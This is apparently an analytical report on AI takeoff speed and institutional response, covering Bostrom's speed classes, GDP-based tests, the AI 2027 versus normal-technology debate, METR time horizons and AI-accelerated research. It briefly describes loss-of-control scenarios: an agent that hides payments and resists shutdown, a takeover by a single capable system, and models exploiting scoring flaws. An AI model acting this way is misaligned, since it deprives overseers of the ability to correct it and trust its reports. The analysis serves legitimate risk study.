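# AI takeoff speed and whether institutions can keep pace

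## The disagreement and the terms needed to judge it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. For years, mostly philosophers and computer scientists studied the subject. It became a practical concern for governments when leading AI companies began planning to automate their own research. Institutions take time to adjust to a new technology because an agency has to notice a problem, draft a rule, hear objections and hire people to enforce it. The question is whether laws, agencies and professions have time to adjust if AI improves at a given speed.

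Some people expect institutions to manage AI sector by sector, as they did with electricity and the car. Others expect AI that does AI research to advance too quickly for institutions to keep up. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because different writers use "slow" and "fast" to mean quite different things.

### When takeoff starts, how long it lasts and whether it is smooth

People often conflate when takeoff begins, how long it lasts and how smooth progress is along the way. A view on one of these does not commit someone to a view on the others.

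The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, pointed out that someone might expect a very long wait for human-level AI and a very quick rise after it. A forecaster can therefore predict a later start, which would give institutions more years to prepare, without predicting a slower takeoff. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The three men's median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything were then 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, as they reported in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the dates had slipped to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They still expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

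Continuous progress means growth without sudden jumps, but it can still be fast, and the AI 2027 team has objected to treating it as "gradual". Critics had predicted that the automation of AI development would increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team agreed and added that its own model contains no discontinuities either. It compared this kind of progress to Mount Everest, where each point lies only slightly above or below the points a millimetre away, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it." Similarly, a quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without a single jump.

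Continuity still matters, because under continuous progress a weaker version of a dangerous capability appears first and gives people something to react to. Whether they can react in time depends on the duration of that progress. Suppose a regulator needs three years to bring a rule into force, and the capability doubles every six months on some measure. By the time the rule takes effect, systems will score 64 times higher than the ones that prompted it, even if progress was smooth throughout.

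### How much time each speed leaves for politics

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration and considered what politics could do in the time available. He measured duration from when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments can try one approach and switch to another if it fails. Universities can train new kinds of experts, people who are losing out can organise campaigns, and countries that fear an arms race can negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Bostrom thought most preparations made before a slow takeoff would become obsolete, because better solutions would emerge during it.

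A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People have some chance to respond but little time to analyse the situation or solve hard coordination problems. In Bostrom's account, they can apply existing systems to the new problem but have no time to build new political systems, surveillance regimes or network security protocols. He also expected turbulence, such as mass protests by laid-off workers that push governments towards higher benefits or a guaranteed income.

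A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves people almost no chance to deliberate, so the outcome depends on what they prepared beforehand. At the slower end of that range, someone might still manage a simple, pre-planned act, comparable to opening the briefcase that holds nuclear launch codes.

Bostrom judged a slow takeoff improbable, mainly because he expected AI to attract more design effort near human level and later to supply that effort itself. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a post in an online reading group on the book, found the argument weak because several of Bostrom's reasons require an AI that reaches human level with easy gains still unused. For example, a machine that reads at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Language models have since developed in roughly that order, which counts against this particular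 route to a sudden leap.

Writers use these labels differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined speed of takeoff much as Bostrom did, but they called a takeoff of months, weeks or days fast and one of years or decades slow. Bostrom would class takeoffs of six months and three years as moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow. The AI 2027 scenario, in which the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months, falls in Bostrom's moderate class. A moderate takeoff is difficult for institutions because only the agencies that exist when it begins will be available to respond.

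Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff partly because it would give safety researchers time to learn what kind of system they were dealing with. They also expected it to give public concern time to spread, perhaps until safety work had at least as much support as work on climate change.

### Measuring takeoff by economic output

Intelligence is hard to measure, and in February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that uses world output instead. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Kokotajlo later presented this test alongside Bostrom's three classes on a page for the research group AI Impacts.

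The word "slow" is misleading, because Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any previous expansion of the world economy. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now grows at about 3 percent and takes more than two decades to double.

He expected this outcome because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an impact. Weaker systems would therefore transform the economy before the most powerful ones appeared. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

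The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raised a technical difficulty with the test. The part of the economy that AI drives can grow steadily for years while it remains too small to show in the total, then overtake the rest within a short span. The test would then classify the takeoff as fast, even though the technology progressed gradually.

A reply to the same post gave a numerical example. It assumed that AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, so that total output is the sum of what each produces, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output had risen from almost nothing to 1 unit, and the total from about 1 to 2. Ordinary growth adds enough to complete that earlier doubling, so the economy just qualifies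 as a slow takeoff. Faster growth in AI output would fail the test. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans, and total output would have risen only about 12 percent over the previous four years, plus ordinary growth.

Kokotajlo made a more damaging objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it could come years before growth speeds up. Before a whole economy can accelerate, firms must design and test products and build factories, and AI must become cheaper than the workers it replaces. A political or military takeover might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. He cites European colonial expansion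 as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850.

Kokotajlo himself called these arguments inconclusive and warned against relying on the historical analogy. They still affect how to read the statistics, because if the point of no return can come before the growth, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence that institutions have plenty of time.

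### The normal-technology view and the loss-of-control view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it. Electricity and the internet are also normal in their sense. They see a long chain of steps between a new capability and its effects on society. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divided the chain into four stages, with an example of each: a capability (large language models), a product (an AI code editor), early adoption (individuals making simple apps with AI) and adaptation (extreme personalisation). In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, the two argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so society has many points at which to intervene.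 In their view, many of the limits on AI's power also lie outside the system, and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They would therefore expect slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI reaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, each better at doing so than the last.

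The AI 2027 team holds the loss-of-control view. In 2025 it expected AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out of it with abilities that would make present arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. AI Futures Project, the team's organisation, responds to the point about slow adoption by arguing that hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt AI but AI companies need not, because they face little regulation and their staff are extremely skilled at using it. A company that had built superintelligence could then use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The team agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that auditing and monitoring are valuable while AI stays close to human level. It expects such controls to fail against far more capable systems with hostile aims, so it puts more weight on alignment,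 which means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations.

People outside this group also believe in the loop. Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance of AI crossing the self-improvement threshold by 2028.

Institutions could also fall behind even if every AI system follows instructions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a period in which AI speeds up research enough to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then have to make a series of consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and other developments, with very little time for each.

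### Four terms in the argument over rules

*Sectoral governance* means regulating AI where people use it, through existing rules and agencies such as those for medicine, finance and transport. When a bank uses AI to decide on mortgages, the agency that already polices lending checks whether the bank is discriminating. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that regulators applied sector-specific rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before the public had ChatGPT. Thompson cites older American precedents, meatpacking and coal mining, which were chaotic and unsafe before they were effectively regulated. The country could absorb the damage from both industries while it waited, but people on the loss-of-control side doubt that it could do so with the most capable AI.

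*Resilience* is society's capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. When worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, defenders paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and patched faster, all without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials to defend against biological attacks.

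Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in defence. It does not depend on slow adoption, since an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They expect a difficult period for schools, hospitals and power grids, and admit that the US federal government has so far done little to build resilience.

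*Frontier regulation* consists of rules on developing the most capable models, including models that a company uses only internally. A law that required an outside audit during training would catch problems early, much as a building inspector does by checking the wiring while the walls are still open. Sectoral rules tend to miss this stage because no patient, borrower or passenger has yet encountered the model.

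*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their developers' or society's wishes in ways people can no longer correct. An AI agent that books a customer to London instead of Paris and reports that the booking went well has failed badly, but the customer can cancel the ticket and stop using the agent. Loss of control would begin if the agent kept buying tickets, hid the payments, and neither the customer, the bank nor the developer could shut it off.

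### What the two teams agree on

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought the two teams together, and their joint essay appeared in Asterisk in November 2025. Some of the participants had searched for strongly held disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop that July and were surprised to find none.

The agreement depends on the term "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which the teams define as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI. Workers move to other tasks when AI automates one of theirs. If it automates part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up only moderately. The AI 2027 team adds that if the approach to strong AGI is drawn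 out, AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first such system exists.

Both teams agree that things would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed, or at least would no longer be useful. They say it might survive if strong AGI were developed and deployed more gradually.

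Progress may be continuous on either account, so continuous progress would not show which team is right. Both teams also regard a secret intelligence explosion, meaning rapid gains in capability that a company keeps to itself, as dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to respond to what they observe, and institutions cannot respond to capabilities they don't know about.

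The teams also made dated forecasts. One was that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in the technical reports for the leading models of 2025. By December 2026 AI had largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so this forecast is on course.

Both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. If AI makes such discoveries before then, both teams will have been too cautious, and their agreement about the next few years will be less reassuring than it looked in 2025.

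An early discovery in mathematics would be weaker evidence about which team is right. A computer can check a proof without waiting for patients, drivers or voters, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for very rapid progress where feedback is that easy to get. Their example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

The teams also expected people to still be doing most jobs in early 2029. This had held up as of May 2026, when Thompson noted average growth and unemployment under 5 percent. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. None of them would be greatly surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

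### Whether the bottleneck lies in the laboratory or in the world

The teams disagree about what holds AI back. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They think it would have to come from a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace, so a company could not produce it in the laboratory by enlarging language models. Their standard example is the self-driving car. Better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data, which improved the software again. This process took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round, whereas AlphaZero went through a similar cycle in hours. They think drug trials and economic policy impose similar limits.

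The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It attributes the delay to how inefficiently present AI learns from data, and argues that this efficiency could improve, even beyond the human level. An AI that needed fewer examples would need fewer rounds of road testing.

The reply works well against any claim that experience must accumulate slowly, but less well where the delay comes from the outside world. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly the AI learns from the results. AI research involves far fewer delays of this sort, since most of its experiments run on computers. Capabilities might therefore advance quickly inside a company while medicine, transport and law changed at their usual pace, and each side could cite evidence for its view. Slow change in hospitals would then be weak evidence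 of what the company's systems could do.

### The four estimates

Institutions keep pace if they can put a working rule, standard or defence in place before a new capability does serious damage. To judge whether they can, a person needs four estimates, in this order:

1. How fast AI capabilities are growing. The answer gives a baseline for how different next year's systems will be from the ones that regulators are studying now.
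2. Whether AI research automation, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI systems, speeds that growth up further or runs into bottlenecks. A baseline from past years is a poor guide if the growth feeds on itself.
3. How soon a new capability has effects outside the laboratory. Useful applications and harmful ones need separate estimates, because a hospital has to reorganise its work around a new tool and a criminal does not.
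4. How long institutions take to respond, counted from the moment a problem becomes visible. If a company keeps the capability secret, that count starts late.

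## Measuring how fast AI capabilities are growing

The first estimate, the growth rate of AI capabilities, usually comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, so part of the case for the loss-of-control view depends on that test.

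### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files contains a list of commands, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

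METR then hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and recorded how long their successful attempts took. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

Next, the models attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands and see the results, and now gives it six runs at each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs to see whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

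For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time a person needs, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. Kwa and colleagues also found that the horizon for 80 percent success is roughly five times shorter. On a curve with that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and on 20 percent of five-hour tasks.

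Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the AI can work alone, as people often assume. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person would. That person is closer to a new contractor than to an experienced employee. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a job that takes a contractor 27 hours would take the maintainer about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

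### What the doubling times can and cannot support

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test set to 228 tasks and reported a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues later reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3, 7 and 10, respectively.

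Much of the apparent acceleration in this sequence comes from the choice of starting date. METR's January update gave a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019 (the same as before), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Comparing the 89 days with November's 3.6 months (about 110 days) could even suggest a slowdown. The choice of tasks matters too, since METR's older set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, rather than 131. Both sets show that horizons on this kind of task have grown faster since 2024, but how much faster is much less certain.

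The horizons of individual models are even less certain. The table gives METR's January estimates for four models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
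| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, or about 13 months of growth at the November rate. It is so wide because the model solved nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving few long ones that could show where it begins to fail. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added harder tasks, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers.

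Most of these problems have little effect on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

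Simple extrapolation has worked fairly well so far. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

Longer-range forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time is right. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, models would reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027 if doubling takes 3.6 months and around the middle of 2028 if it takes seven. Kwa and colleagues had projected that this would happen between late 2028 and early 2031.

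### Pretraining loss as a second measure

A time horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to choose. Pretraining loss involves no tasks at all. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a short word or part of one) from the text before it. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

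Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. Lower is better.

AI companies used to keep their models' losses private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The models' capabilities changed enormously while their predictions improved only modestly. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model that produced the mathematics.

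Two days later, METR staff calculated the rates in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) by fitting two straight lines to the 13 models, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times faster. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

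The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the rate should drop once the backlog is cleared. The data fit this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. There is less than a year of data since the break, which is too little to distinguish a backlog from a lasting change.

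The measurement also has weaknesses. OpenAI's sample of unseen code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was.

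A bigger problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also publishes Anthropic's own curve. That curve falls over time too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Their METR horizons differ even more, at about five minutes and two hours.

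Loss therefore barely moved while time horizons were growing quickly, and anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025. The fall in loss suggests that a second source of improvement has resumed. It does not confirm the 3.6-month doubling time, because loss and time horizons respond to different stages of training.

### Benchmarks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check whether the model succeeded. Developers can also apply reinforcement learning most easily to this kind of work, so AI may improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

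The research group Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capability for a speed-up. Three had accelerated around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on a test that allows only five attempts at submitting code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not focused their training on that setting.

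Results on open-ended work are weaker too. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tasks from METR's November report that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

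METR agrees that horizons on its tasks are longer than they would be on ordinary work, but this need not affect the growth rate. If the horizon on real work is always a tenth of the horizon on benchmark tasks, it doubles just as often. Kwa and colleagues tested this by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves.

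The writer Ramez Naam disputes the constant ratio in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared benchmark-based horizons at 80 percent success with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI, and found that the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the gap is widening, and the benchmark overstates both the length of the horizons and their growth rate.

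Naam's data come from real work, a considerable advantage over METR's. But they cover only four months, and he had to estimate the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. Also, if more than a fifth of the jobs that staff give an AI are ones nobody can do, no model can reach his 80 percent threshold at any task length. METR avoids this problem by confirming that a person can complete each task. The comparison is strong evidence that a 27-hour horizon does not carry over to office work, but weaker evidence about how fast AI is improving at such work.

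### Accuracy and reliability

A time horizon is an average over successes and failures, so two models with the same time horizon can differ greatly in usefulness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Reliability can be divided into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an AI system gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works after slight changes in conditions, such as a user rewording the request. Predictability is whether anyone can tell beforehand, including from the confidence it expresses, which tasks it will get wrong. Safety depends on how much damage it does when it fails.

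Suppose two systems each complete 70 percent of the tasks in an office. One always fails on the same 30 percent, so the staff learn which tasks those are and do them by hand. The other fails on a different 30 percent each day, so someone has to check all of its work, which may take as long as doing it. Both systems are equally accurate, but only the first saves much labour.

Real models fall between these cases. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

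METR replies that its 80 percent horizons, though shorter, have grown at about the same rate as its 50 percent ones, and it expects the same at higher success rates. But many uses in medicine or finance need a success rate closer to 99 percent, and METR says that measuring this would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Success rates are also a poor measure of predictability and safety, two of the Princeton dimensions.

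Unpredictable failures matter less when answers are easy to check. If a system succeeds 70 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will be correct 97 percent of the time. In mathematics, a proof-checking program can then identify the correct one. Low reliability is therefore a smaller obstacle in mathematics and much of programming than in a hospital. Retrying doesn't help, however, if the system always fails on the same tasks.

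### Why "twice as capable" has no fixed meaning

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI could handle was doubling, which is a different claim. Distance in metres has a true zero and equal units, so four metres is twice two metres. Capability has neither, so nobody can say whether a model that handles two-hour tasks is twice as good as one that handles one-hour tasks.

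The same progress can be accurately described as explosive or slight, depending on the scale used to measure it. From GPT-4o to o3, the time horizon grew more than twentyfold, the capability score rose by 22 points, and pretraining loss hardly changed.

Even within one scale, equal steps may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made growth in those years look faster than it was. This effect cannot explain the growth since then, from about one hour to 27 hours, because all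 of it was above 30 minutes.

Several measures of AI capabilities began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizons also began growing faster later in 2024. This agreement is useful but limited evidence that progress sped up, because both measures include many of the coding tasks that companies were training their models to do.

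A speed-up in the industry-wide trend can also come from a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous author, separates the index by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, so counting these as two successive doublings for the whole field would wrongly imply that progress had become four times as fast.

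Institutions can do without a scale for AI capability. A regulator needs to know how many months it will be until AI can do a particular thing, such as find serious flaws in banking software without help. Growth rates help to estimate that date, but they do not show what is causing the growth, including how much of it is due to AI itself.

### A checklist for a new growth claim

1. Identify what doubled. Task length, index points and loss do not convert into one another, and none of them is capability itself.
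2. Recalculate from a different starting date. If the rate changes a lot, quote a range.
3. Compare the claimed change with the error range, especially for a new model that solves almost every task.
4. Check whether the tasks or the scoring changed since the last estimate, and whether one company accounts for the whole effect.
5. Find out who judged success. Results that a program can check say little about work that needs a person's judgement.
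6. Look for the success rate at 80 percent or higher, and for what happens when the model repeats the same task.

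## Finding out how much AI already speeds up AI research

Capabilities can grow faster because a company buys more computing power, hires more people or gets more help from AI. AI's help matters most for takeoff, since better models could give still more help. AI companies published a lot about this help in 2026. Most of their figures measure activity inside the company, such as the amount of code it produces, and many of these are very large. The few figures on how quickly models improve are much smaller.

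### Code volume

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026 the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

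The 80 percent figure measures who writes the code, not how fast the work goes. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and that share doesn't measure how fast programmers work either. If an engineer spent as long specifying and checking Claude's code as she used to spend typing her own, Claude could write all of it without saving her any time.

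The eightfold figure is more useful because it compares output per person, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity over quality. Code output has also grown outside AI companies. GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved changes to code) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate, but few users would say that software is improving 14 times as fast.

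Some of the new code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of work.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

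Researchers also choose problems, discuss results and wait for experiments to finish. Suppose coding takes half of their time, AI makes it eight times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. A ten-day project then takes about 5.6 days, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic already faces this limit because its staff produce code faster than people can review it.

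In that example the volume of code would also rise only 1.8-fold, since each project would need as much code as before. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so its staff are probably using much more code per finding. They may test more variants of an idea, or build tools they used to do without. The extra code is worth something, but probably less than the code they would have written anyway.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, tried to estimate how much. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. A simple model of this kind is:

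research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output increases by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, useful code increases only fourfold, and output doubles.

Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, for two reasons given in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms, and faster researchers help only with the algorithms. Second, finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour.

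With these assumptions, a 2.8-fold gain in research labour makes algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms previously supplied half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, models improve about 1.3 times as fast, so eight times the code would produce roughly a third more progress. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these shares precisely, but the gain shrinks at each step for any plausible shares.

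### What staff report about their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, so it excluded jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic found the answers plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

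*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains what a true fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its present AI and giving up AI in exchange for technical staff who get four hours of work done in every hour, including their meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much.

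METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". These faults could have biased the results in either direction.

METR's own trial gives a more specific reason to expect people to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20 percent longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

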